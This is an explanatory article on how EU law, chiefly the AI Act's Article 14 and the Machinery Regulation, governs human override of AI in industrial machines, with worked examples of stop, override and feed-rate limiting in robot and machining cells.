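# Human override of AI in industrial machinery and the principles of safety integration

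## AI in machines and the laws that cover it

Human override of AI in industrial machinery is a person's ability to set aside a decision made by a machine's AI system, whether by ignoring or replacing the decision, undoing its effects or stopping the machine. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, known as the AI Act, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to provide for that ability. EU machinery law, by contrast, requires designers to make the machine safe in itself first and to rely on people's care and attention last. A machine with AI in it can be subject to both requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, covers the safety of new machines and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

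### Two jobs for AI in one robot

A driverless robot that carries pallets from a warehouse to an assembly line can use AI for two different jobs. One program sets the order in which the robot fetches pallets, the aisles it uses and its speed. Another searches camera images for people and brakes the robot when somebody steps into its path. The same engineers may have written both programs with the same machine-learning tools, but the robot can crush someone's foot if the second program fails to detect them, whereas a bad plan mostly wastes time.

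Braking for people is a *safety function*, which in the Machinery Regulation means a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The camera, the detection software and their connection to the brakes together form a *protective device*, which is any device other than a physical barrier that reduces risk. (A fence along the robot's lane would be a *guard*.) The protective device has to bring the robot to a *safe state*, in which it no longer endangers anyone. On a level, empty floor, that state is standstill. Standstill is not safe if the robot's load is pressing someone against a rack, because the load keeps hurting them until the robot backs away.

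The two laws define *safety component* differently. Under the Machinery Regulation, it is a physical or digital part that a supplier sells separately and that serves a safety function. Its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A detection camera from a specialist supplier meets this definition, but the same detector developed in-house and built into the robot does not, because nobody sells it separately. The AI Act's definition doesn't require separate sale, so it covers both. Only the AI Act's definition matters for deciding what is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May 2026.

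### Which AI counts as high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act applies to an AI system that meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national governments have authorised to assess products.

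A part can be a safety component in two ways. Its purpose may be to prevent or reduce risk to people or property, as with the robot's person detector. The Commission gives nearly the same example for machinery, a vision system that spots people in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot. Or the part may have another purpose, but its failure would endanger someone. The Commission's examples include AI that aims a crop sprayer to save chemicals and could spray a bystander, and AI that tunes a household gas burner for efficiency and could, in some designs, cause carbon monoxide to form. Under the guidelines, failure includes missed detections, late outputs and gradual drift in performance, but the danger has to be more than a theoretical possibility.

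EU legislators revised the definition of a safety component in July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI ("the 2026 amendment"), because they thought the old wording risked covering too much. Recital 7, in the explanatory preamble, excludes AI intended solely for user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality checks unrelated to safety. A new Article 6(1a) puts much the same list into the law itself. However, Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the exclusion is narrower than recital 7 alone suggests. Two European trade-union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), warn in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that any further narrowing could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. Under the adopted wording, such braking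 still fits the definition, both by its purpose and by the consequences of its failure.

The robot's planner is less clear-cut. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the detector picks out people up to 3 metres away, takes half a second to react, and works brakes that slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance in metres is then

d = 0.5v + v² / 3,

with the speed v in metres per second. At 1.5 m/s the robot stops within 1.5 metres, well inside the detector's range. At 3 m/s it needs 4.5 metres, and it will reach a person standing 3 metres away before it can stop. If the planner is free to command 3 m/s, an error in planning can defeat the detector, and the planner looks like a safety component. If a separate speed limiter holds the robot to 1.5 m/s whatever the planner commands, the same error only wastes time. Identical planning software can fall on either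 side of the definition, depending on what the designer has put around it.

The second condition depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation (not the AI Act's Annex I). Part A lists six categories of product that always need a notified body. Two of them concern AI: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in, where the requirement covers only those systems. Part B lists 19 categories, including protective devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. The maker of a Part B product may certify its own work only if it follows harmonised standards (European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal) or equivalent Commission specifications that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it too needs a notified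 body. Makers of unlisted machines always certify their own work.

The meaning of "self-evolving" has not been settled. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, argued that the term covers only systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Under a broader reading, it objected, even the most basic deterministic AI would need outside checking whenever it served a safety function. The Commission's officials read the term more widely and proposed a test of predictability, under which a machine has an AI-powered safety feature if nobody can predict how it will react. CEMA agreed that unpredictable machine-learning systems belong on the list, which narrows the disagreement.

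The difference between the two readings matters most for a detector that its maker trains once and then freezes. Under CEMA's reading, that detector is not self-evolving and belongs in Part B. Under the Commission's, it probably belongs in Part A, because a frozen network's response to a new scene is hard to predict, even if the same image always gets the same answer. The word "evolving" supports CEMA's reading, but the apparent aim is outside scrutiny of behaviour that the maker cannot fully foresee, which supports the Commission's.

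Whether a machine falls under Part A or Part B may not matter for its high-risk status. In April 2025 the Commission was sure only about Part A, but its draft guidelines of May 2026 treat the two parts alike. Under the draft, a maker's option to certify its own product by following standards does not change the classification. Part B makers will also find it hard in practice to avoid assessment by a notified body, at least for now. No harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation existed when the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP reviewed the position in August 2026 (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026), and the Commission had told the expert group that a Part B maker without complete standards cannot legally avoid third-party assessment. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The Commission leaves authoritative interpretation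 to the EU's Court of Justice (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026, part on general principles).

Annex I of the Machinery Regulation does not list ordinary mobile robots, so one fitted with a conventional laser scanner instead of an AI detector needs no third-party assessment. Its planner therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, even if a planning error could hurt someone. Similar software controlling a hand-loaded metal press, which Part B lists, seems to be high-risk. This odd result follows from Article 6(1)'s use of the list in machinery law, and the draft guidelines offer no machinery example that would test it.

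The law still covers the planner even though it falls outside the high-risk class. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which sets out the essential health and safety requirements, requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards from self-evolving behaviour in machines that work with some autonomy. The Commission's remark to the expert group that AI which is not a safety feature would be outside the Regulation's scope can hardly be right for the machine as a whole. A user that adds its own AI to the robot, such as a factory, legally becomes the manufacturer, with the same duties, if the addition creates a new hazard that requires protective devices and changes to the safety controls.

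### The move from the AI Act to machinery law

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under the laws in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, very little of the Act applies directly, and the product law has to impose the Act's requirements on makers instead. Machinery was originally in Section A, but the 2026 amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to Section B, as machinery makers had lobbied for. The only parts of the Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are Article 6(1), which classifies it as high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's amending and closing provisions.

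The legislators gave overlap between the two laws as their reason. According to EUROGIP, a maker should not have to put an AI component through one assessment under the AI Act and then the complete machine through another. IBF Solutions, a firm that sells software and training for product compliance, points out that AI in a machine can still be high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as evaluating workers. The Act's requirements for those uses apply directly from 2 December 2027.

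For high-risk AI under Article 6(1), the maker's duties depend on when the machine reaches the market.

| Machine reaches the market | Machinery law | High-risk AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 January 2027 | Directive 2006/42/EC | None yet for machinery |
| 20 January 2027 to 1 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation | None yet, unless the Commission's delegated act applies early |
| From 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements added to its Annex III | The delegated act's version of the AI Act's requirements |

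Ståhl and Romani call the wait until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". That is fair for AI-specific rules, such as those on training data or human oversight, but less so for machine safety in general. From January 2027, the maker of an AI person detector must meet all the relevant requirements of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, assess how the detector's behaviour may foreseeably evolve, and take it to a notified body if it belongs in Part A. National authorities can demand the source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance.

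Under the original timetable, every rule in the AI Act was to apply by 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for all products under Annex I, so machinery would have faced this one-year delay even if it had not moved from Section A to Section B.

### What the delegated act has to contain

The amendment changed Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation to require the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers that a law gives it. The additions must reflect the "relevant requirements" in a list of AI Act provisions. The list covers all of Chapter III, Section 2, which includes risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight (Article 14, the source of the override requirement) and accuracy. It also covers Article 17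 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring products after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act.

The words "relevant" and "reflect" in the mandate leave the Commission room to reword the requirements. EUROGIP expects the effect to depend on the exact text and on how far the Commission adapts the requirements to machines. The Commission could hardly drop human oversight altogether, because Article 14 is in the section that the mandate names, but it could write a version quite different from the original.

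The list omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. One of these duties is to assign oversight to people with the right competence and training. The omission makes sense in a law aimed at manufacturers, but it means the delegated act can require a robot maker to build in an override without requiring the factory to have anyone on hand who can use it. That duty would have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law.

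No draft of the delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026. IBF Solutions still describes the delegated acts as "envisaged" in an overview it updated on 11 November. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts the act. The European Parliament and the Council then have two months to object, and either can extend that to four. To be sure of meeting the August 2028 date, the Commission would need to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028. The amendment's machinery provisions contain no fallback if the act is late, so the AI Act's requirements would not apply again and the situation in the middle row of the table would last longer.

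The rules for models already on sale are also unsettled. Under the AI Act, a maker that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Under machinery law, by contrast, each unit must normally meet the rules in force when it reaches the market. A robot maker planning a long production run will want the delegated act to specify which approach applies to its AI.

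### Standards in the meantime

A maker who follows a harmonised standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but it spares the maker from proving separately that the product meets each of those requirements. Under Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, added by the 2026 amendment, high-risk AI in a machine is presumed to meet the Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI if it complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards. This applies until machinery has its own AI standards.

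EUROGIP presents this provision as a bridge to the delegated act, but it lapses when the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation or adopts common specifications (its own substitute for missing standards), which could happen well after August 2028. Until the delegated act exists, Annex III contains no requirements specifically for high-risk AI, so there is little for the presumption to cover. In 2027 a robot maker can follow an AI Act standard as preparation, but the legal benefit is doubtful. Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee, which is a fair objection for this period. An AI Act standard also would not seem to free a Part B maker from the notified body, because that exemption requires standards specific to the category of machine.

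There are few standards to adapt or follow. In January 2025 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for new machinery standards, including ones on AI-powered safety features, with the most urgent due by 20 January 2026. At the Commission's expert group that April, the CEN-CENELEC rapporteur knew of no machinery committee working on AI specifically, and suggested that this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. According to IBF Solutions, the Official Journal first cited a standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems and helps a company organise its compliance work. As of mid-November, robot makers had no cited AI Act standard to follow when designing the override itself.

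## The case for a human override

The legislators' case for an override starts with the risks a manufacturer cannot identify before selling a machine. When the European Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation in 2021, one of its concerns was whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine-learning applications before sale (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202*, 2021). In recital 12 of the final law, legislators describe machines that depend less on operators and can learn new actions, and cite a 2020 Commission report that found gaps in product safety law, including the machinery directive. Under recital 32, manufacturers should assess the risks of any *intended* evolution in a machine's behaviour, which leaves open what happens if the behaviour evolves differently.

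Legislators restated the argument in Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, which lists risks they regard as specific to AI: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. In their view, the AI Act addresses these risks and so complements product law rather than duplicating it. This reasoning still applies to machinery, even though the Act no longer covers it directly, because the delegated act must offer consistent protection.

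A conventional risk assessment covers the parts that can fail, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that goes dead, and for each fault the engineer adds something that detects it or makes it harmless. But a trained model can command a dangerous movement while every part works as built, because the situation differs from its training data. Self-tests do not detect this error, and an engineer cannot read through the model's parameters to find the other situations that would trigger it. A machinist standing beside the machine may still see that the cutter is heading for a clamp, and an override lets the machinist intervene.

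This is a strong reason to have something outside the AI that can override it, but a weaker reason for it to be a person. A fixed speed limiter also limits the effects of an AI error without understanding it, and it does not get tired. However, a person can respond to situations for which nobody thought to set a limit, which are the ones a maker's risk assessment is likely to miss.

Some evidence suggests that the means to stop an AI system are often missing. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop had been possible but was absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity in cases of physical harm, and mostly legal or institutional in cases of economic and informational harm. The finding on physical harm supports putting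 the duty on the machine's designers. However, the incidents cover AI of every kind, and whether a stop "was possible" is a judgement about something that never happened, so the 80 percent should not be read as a figure for factories.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 of the AI Act sets out legal duties based on this argument. The Commission's delegated act must reflect Article 14, so the article's wording is the best guide to the requirements machine makers will face from August 2028. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs.

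Paragraph 1 requires makers to design high-risk AI, including suitable interface tools, so that "natural persons" can oversee it effectively while it is in use. That term excludes companies and other AI systems as overseers. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the wording to a flaw in the Commission's 2021 draft, which gave oversight to the "user", a term that included companies.

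Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, "in particular where such risks persist" after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight therefore mainly addresses the risk that remains after the rest of the design work, and does not replace that work.

Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The maker can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The idea of a sliding scale goes back to the Commission's expert group on AI, which thought that intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision, as Griesel and Matschak report. For machinery, leaving measures to the deployer looks unreliable, because the delegated act need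 not require deployers to carry them out.

Paragraph 4 contains most of the substance. It lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Points (a) to (c) concern knowledge. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits and monitor its operation, though the paragraph does not specify whether monitoring must be continuous. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and to interpret that output correctly. The Commission's first draft required full understanding, Parliament asked only for sufficient understanding, and the final text uses the word "properly". Points (d) and (e) cover the overseers' powers to act.

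Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm matches made by remote biometric identification systems, and has no bearing on machine control.

The legislators explained their intentions further in the preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*). Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that the system has built-in operating limits it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the role. The system should also help them decide "if, when and how to intervene", which takes more than a button. A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, so VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from the German electrical engineering association, overstates the position when it tells providers that they *must* build in such limits. Building them in is still sensible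 engineering, and a safe override requires a limit of this kind.

### Five powers in one machining cell

Points (d) and (e) list five powers: to disregard, override or reverse an output, to intervene in the operation, and to stop the system. The Act does not define any of them, but their ordinary meanings differ, and a machine can provide one power without the others.

In a hypothetical machining cell, a milling cutter shapes metal blocks inside a guarded enclosure while a robot loads and unloads them. An AI system reads the cutter's load and vibration and uses them to set its path and *feed rate*, the speed at which the cutter advances through the metal. An AI that only made cutting faster might well fall outside the high-risk class, like the warehouse robot's planner, but in this example the AI falls inside it.

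| Power | What the person does | Example in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves the AI's output unused | Runs the part on the ordinary program and ignores the AI's path |
| Override | Puts their own decision in its place | Sets the feed to 600 mm a minute where the AI chose 1,200 |
| Reverse | Undoes the effect of an output already acted on | Restores the earlier settings after new ones spoil a part |
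| Intervene | Changes the operation while the AI keeps working | Caps the feed for the rest of the batch |
| Stop | Ends the operation in a safe state | Halts the cut with the part still clamped |

A person can disregard an output only if the machine doesn't act on it first. The AI works out the path once for each part, so the controller can show it on a screen and wait for the machinist to accept it. But if the AI updates the feed rate ten times a second, it produces 36,000 values an hour, too many for anyone to consider one by one. The machinist can then disregard the AI's feed rates only by switching it off for the whole job, so the cell needs an ordinary program to fall back on, with feed rates that the maker has tested separately. If the maker drops that program because the AI has made it redundant, the machinist can no longer disregard the AI's feed rates.

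Machinery law already requires some of what this needs. Under Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a machine whose operating modes need different protective measures or working procedures must have a lockable selector, with each position clearly identifiable and tied to a single mode. "AI off" could be one of those positions. Section 1.1.6 of the same annex requires makers, where relevant, to adapt autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions, and the reasons for them, to operators. A machinist needs this information before rejecting a path. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require human approval before the AI's output takes effect. Griesel and Matschak point out that the Commission proposed prior approval as one possible measure in a 2020 policy paper, but legislators did not adopt it.

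An override needs a rule for which value wins. Write f_AI for the AI's feed rate, f_H for the machinist's and f_max for the highest feed that the risk assessment allows. The controller should then apply

feed = min(f_H, f_max) while an override is active, and min(f_AI, f_max) otherwise.

The limit is applied after the choice between the person's command and the AI's, so neither can exceed it. This matches section 1.2.1 of Annex III, under which the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard. In practice, f_max has to be stored in a part of the controller that the AI cannot write to. This also provides the limit that recital 73 calls for.

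The controller should also hold the person's value until someone deliberately releases it. If the AI writes a new feed value a tenth of a second after the machinist turns the dial, the machinist has overridden only one value out of 36,000. A display should show whether the person or the AI is setting the feed. The Regulation allows makers to restrict functions to certain categories of operator, so a machinist might be allowed to adjust the feed within a tested range, while only a programmer can edit the path. It also requires that using one control position locks out the others, except for stop controls, so an engineer in a remote office and a machinist on the floor cannot both override the cell at once.

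Paths are harder to override safely than feed rates. Someone who types in new coordinates under pressure can send the cutter into a clamp. A better design would offer a few alternative paths that the maker has already checked, or check any new path for collisions before the cutter moves.

A controller cannot restore metal that has been cut, but it can restore its settings if it saved them before each change. A useful saved state would include the path program, the feed limits, the tool measurements and, where the AI keeps learning in service, the model version. The saved state also has to fit the machine as it is now. If a machinist has since replaced a 100 mm cutter with a 120 mm one, restoring the old tool length would make the new cutter plunge 20 mm too deep, so the controller should check which tool is fitted before it restores anything. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to enable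 a five-year log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and to retain data on safety-related decisions for one year. Those records are meant to prove conformity to the authorities, and although they can identify an earlier version, they do not provide a way to restore it.

Once a machine has cut a part, its controller can withdraw the cutter, mark the part as suspect and keep the robot from passing it on, but it cannot restore the metal. Because people can do little to reverse outputs with lasting physical effects, the designer has to let them reject the tool path before the cut.

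Intervening is gentler than stopping and broader than overriding a single value. The machinist might cap the feed, bar the cutter from one corner of the part, or pause the cell after the current pass. The AI has to receive the new constraint and plan within it. Otherwise it will keep planning paths through the barred corner, the controller will keep rejecting them, and the cell will stall. Recital 73's guidance on when and how to intervene is most useful here. A warning that vibration is rising is more helpful if it includes a recommendation to lower the feed or inspect the cutter, because the machinist then has an action to consider.

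Sometimes a person has to intervene from inside the enclosure, with a guard open or a protective device switched off. The Regulation then requires the mode selector to do four things at once: disable every other mode, allow hazardous movement only while the person holds down a control, keep the risk reduced, and prevent any sensor input from triggering hazardous movement. An AI that moves the cutter in response to sensor readings can't remain in charge under those conditions. If the selector can't meet all four, the maker must provide other measures that make the intervention zone safe.

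Article 14 describes the power to stop in the most detail. It specifies a "stop" button, or a similar procedure, that brings "the system" to a halt in a safe state. Read literally, "the system" is the AI, but halting the AI program may not stop the machine, because a badly designed controller can hold the last feed command and keep cutting. The stop command therefore has to act on the machine itself, downstream of the AI.

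A safe halt must also follow the right order. If the spindle stops turning while the feed continues, the cutter can snap. If the clamps lose power while the spindle still turns, the part can fly out, and a vertical axis without a brake can drop. So the controller should stop the feed, withdraw the cutter if the way is clear, and then stop the spindle, keeping the brakes and clamps engaged throughout. Annex III already requires that no moving part or held workpiece falls or flies out, and that stop controls also halt connected equipment, such as the loading robot, if leaving it running would be dangerous. The annex distinguishes a normal stop, which is followed by cutting power to the moving parts, from an operational stop, which keeps the power on and monitors the standstill. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and may trigger protective movements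 such as withdrawing the cutter.

Legislators added the words "safe state" during negotiations, after critics objected that the Commission's original stop button could be dangerous, for instance if someone switched off an AI system that was monitoring a patient's vital signs during surgery. Parliament also wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or impair performance. The final text omits this exception. Griesel and Matschak, working from the provisional text of early 2024, find the omission hard to understand. It does limited harm in the case of the stop, because a stop that leaves the cell in a dangerous condition does not bring it to a safe state. The other four powers lack that qualifier and depend on the general words "appropriate and proportionate".

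Perez complains that Article 14 doesn't settle who may stop a system, when they may do so or what counts as a safe state. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping, and none that fully covers when operation may resume. The gap is smaller for machines. Under Annex III, releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart. Somebody must then give a deliberate start command, unless the machine is in automatic mode and can restart without creating a hazard. The annex also requires emergency stop controls to be clearly visible and within quick reach. It doesn't specify who may use them, but a sensible maker would let anyone stop the cell and allow only trained staff to restart it.

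People may not press a stop button even when anyone can reach it. Perez recounts a case at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell and got caught at the bottom of an escalator. Passengers went by for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

### The correction clause in machinery law

The Machinery Regulation has its own clause that resembles the override requirement. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour, or with logic designed for varying levels of autonomy. It must be "possible at all times to correct" such a machine "in order to maintain its inherent safety".

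The clause goes further than Article 14 in three respects. It covers any machine of the kind described, whether or not its AI is high-risk under the AI Act, so it can apply to the warehouse robot's planner that falls outside that category. It applies from 20 January 2027, more than eighteen months before the high-risk requirements. It also has no equivalent of Article 14's qualifier "appropriate and proportionate".

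In other respects the correction clause demands less than Article 14, which gives its powers to people with an oversight role. The clause doesn't mention a person, so the correction could come from a machinist at the controls, a service technician, the maker's software team or, on a literal reading, another control system. It also doesn't mention displays, training or a stop button, although other parts of Annex III cover displays and stop buttons.

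The two provisions also differ in that Article 14(4)(d) concerns an output and the correction clause concerns the machine, so a machine could satisfy either one and fail the other. When the machinist cuts the feed from 1,200 to 600 mm a minute on one part, they override the AI without correcting the cell, and the AI may choose 1,200 again on the next part. If the maker retrains the model or lowers f_max, it corrects the cell without anyone overriding a particular decision.

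Their purposes differ as well. Under Article 14, people deal mainly with risks that remain after the other safeguards. The correction clause refers to *inherent safety*, which belongs to the design stage, when the designer removes or reduces hazards. The clause thus appears to be about keeping a learning machine as safe as its designer made it. Two other requirements in section 1.2.1 fit that reading: the control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A right to correct does not let an operator raise the feed past its safety limit.

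"At all times" is ambiguous. It could mean at any moment during operation, so that the cell must accept a correction in the middle of a cut, or throughout the machine's life, so that the maker must still be able to fix the model ten years after selling the machine. The plain words cover both, and a cautious maker would provide for both. On either reading, the clause requires that correction always be possible, but it doesn't require someone to be always present to make it.

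Official guidance does not yet settle the point. The Commission released the first chapters of its guide to the Machinery Regulation in October 2026, and its machinery expert group endorsed them on 5 November. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapter that discusses section 1.2.1 explains only point (a), on withstanding stresses and outside interference, and point (f), on the log of safety software. The editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions or finished the notes on autonomous mobile machines. The guide will also not be binding.

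### The draft standard and the Spanish guideline

European standards bodies have begun to turn Article 14 into technical requirements. They originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency in one standard, Part 1 of the EN 18229 series. The German standards institute DIN (2026) now lists Part 1 as covering only logging, and oversight has its own Part 3. DIN (2026) published the English draft of Part 3, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

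Clause 5.7 of the draft sets functional requirements for "designated person intervention functions". After a general part, it has separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition", according to the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Treating the first three separately supports the view that a maker can't meet Article 14 with one all-purpose button. The fourth heading emphasizes the state the system ends up in, which suits machinery well. The clause has no separate heading for "intervene", but the draft uses "intervention" as the umbrella term for all these functions.

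Clause 5.7 takes up about two pages, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the draft, describes the document as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle the order in which a spindle and its clamps should release. Two other subclauses matter to machine builders, one on "reaction timeframe" and one on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Their inclusion shows that the drafters recognise that some outputs come too fast for a person. The annex on legal requirements relates the standard to the AI Act but not to the Machinery Regulation.

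Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, gives more practical advice in a non-binding guideline (AESIA, 2025). The guideline, revised in December 2025, grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under regulatory supervision. It describes three arrangements. With a human *in command*, a person carries ultimate responsibility and makes the critical decisions, which AESIA wants in every case. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself, and a person reviews the action afterwards and can reverse it. For high-risk AI, the agency usually recommends approval in advance because harm may be hard to undo.

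That advice fits the cell's path, which a machinist can approve once per part, but not the feed rate. AESIA accepts that approving every action is often impossible when there are too many of them. Reviewing the feed afterwards is little use if the cutter has already broken. The cell needs a person who can step in during the cut, backed by fixed limits. AESIA's earlier description of human control, as intervention during the system's life cycle and monitoring of its operation, allows this, but its later definition of a human on the loop does not. Neither of AESIA's worked examples, an insulin pump whose doses a doctor approves and a system for awarding family aid, involves moving machinery. AESIA also calls for a mechanism that deactivates the system immediately, whatever the arrangement for human control. In the cell, immediate deactivation is safe only if the controller then carries out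 the rest of the stopping sequence.

Two of AESIA's other suggestions carry over more easily. One is a *forced-error mode*, which tests whether overseers notice when the system is made to produce some wrong outputs. The agency would confine this to test environments, and a cell maker could run it in simulation or with the cutter well clear of any metal. The other is to record both what the AI proposed or did and what the person finally chose. If machinists repeatedly lower the AI's feed rate on the same alloy, the maker can see this in the records and has good reason to look for a fault in the model and correct it.

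## The case for building protection into the machine first

An override protects people only if somebody notices the problem in time, understands it and responds correctly. Safety engineers treat human alertness as the least dependable safeguard because it varies with the person, the hour and what else is happening in the workshop. A fence, by contrast, protects a tired operator as well as an alert one. Engineers support stop buttons, but they want a machine to be acceptably safe even when nobody presses one.

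### The order of protective measures

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation makes this view a legal duty. Under section 1.1.2, the *principles of safety integration*, a manufacturer must do three things in the order given:

1. Eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks through the design itself.
2. Take the necessary protective measures against risks that the design cannot eliminate.
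3. Inform users of the risks that remain because those measures fall short, and specify any training or protective equipment they need.

Each duty applies to the risk that remains after the previous duty has been met, so a maker that could have fitted a guard may not put up a warning sign instead. The section covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the machine's whole lifetime, including transport and dismantling.

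ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine risk assessment, uses the same sequence, which it calls the three-step method: inherently safe design, then safeguarding and complementary protective measures, then information for use. Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that removing a hazard is better than guarding against it, and that a mechanism that detects and deals with a dangerous situation is better than a warning sign.

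The current edition of ISO 12100 dates from 2010, and its revision is late. According to the Italian compliance publisher Certifico (2026), two drafts failed ISO votes, one put to ballot in December 2024 and another at the end of 2025. Voting on a third draft closed on 15 September 2026. The 2010 edition doesn't cover every requirement of the Machinery Regulation, and as of late September it had no harmonised status under that law. The Regulation may therefore take effect in January 2027 without a harmonised general standard. Makers would still have to follow the order of measures, because it is in the law itself, but the method they have used for years would carry no presumption of conformity.

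The revision has also caused disagreement about physical guards. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, France objected that the draft conflicted with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers, because it would accept other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are not practical. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only way to comply. The group agreed that the draft needed work. The outcome will affect how freely makers can replace guards with devices such as AI cameras that detect people.

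### A robot cell in three steps

Suppose a robot arm lifts 10 kg metal castings out of a bin and stacks them on a pallet. An AI system uses camera images of the bin to choose a casting and plan the arm's path. A worker replaces full pallets with empty ones about four times an hour. The arm could strike or crush the worker, and the gripper could drop a casting.

The designer starts with the layout and the mechanics. If a conveyor carries full pallets out of the cell, nobody has to go near the arm during normal production. Hard mechanical stops can keep the arm from swinging over the walkway, and springs can hold the gripper closed if the air supply fails. A slower arm also does less damage. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², so 40 kg of moving mass carries 80 joules at 2 metres per second but only 5 joules at half a metre per second. None of these measures depends on the AI planning well. They can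 reduce output, though, and Adler and Klaes point out that limiting the speed and force of a robot working beside people lowers its performance.

Protective measures come next. A fence surrounds the cell, and opening its gate stops the arm. A light curtain covers the opening where pallets leave, far enough from the arm that it stops before anyone can reach it. If the arm needs half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the curtain must be at least 0.8 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. A separate safety controller blocks any movement that is too fast or outside the permitted zone, whatever path the AI has planned.

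The maker covers the remaining risks in the instructions. For example, a casting may slip while a technician clears a jam, so the maker specifies training and safety footwear for that job.

Where a human override fits in the three steps depends on its purpose. The steps do not apply when a worker rejects the AI's choice of casting because the grip would scratch it, since that is a production decision. A worker who hits the stop because the arm is heading for a colleague is using a protective measure. ISO 12100 classes the emergency stop as a *complementary protective measure*, which puts it in the second step, next to the guards. But the button works only if somebody presses it in time, and for that the maker has to rely on training and instructions, which belong to the third step. The protection it gives is therefore only as dependable as the information for users, so the maker has to reduce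 the cell's risk to an acceptable level before adding the override.

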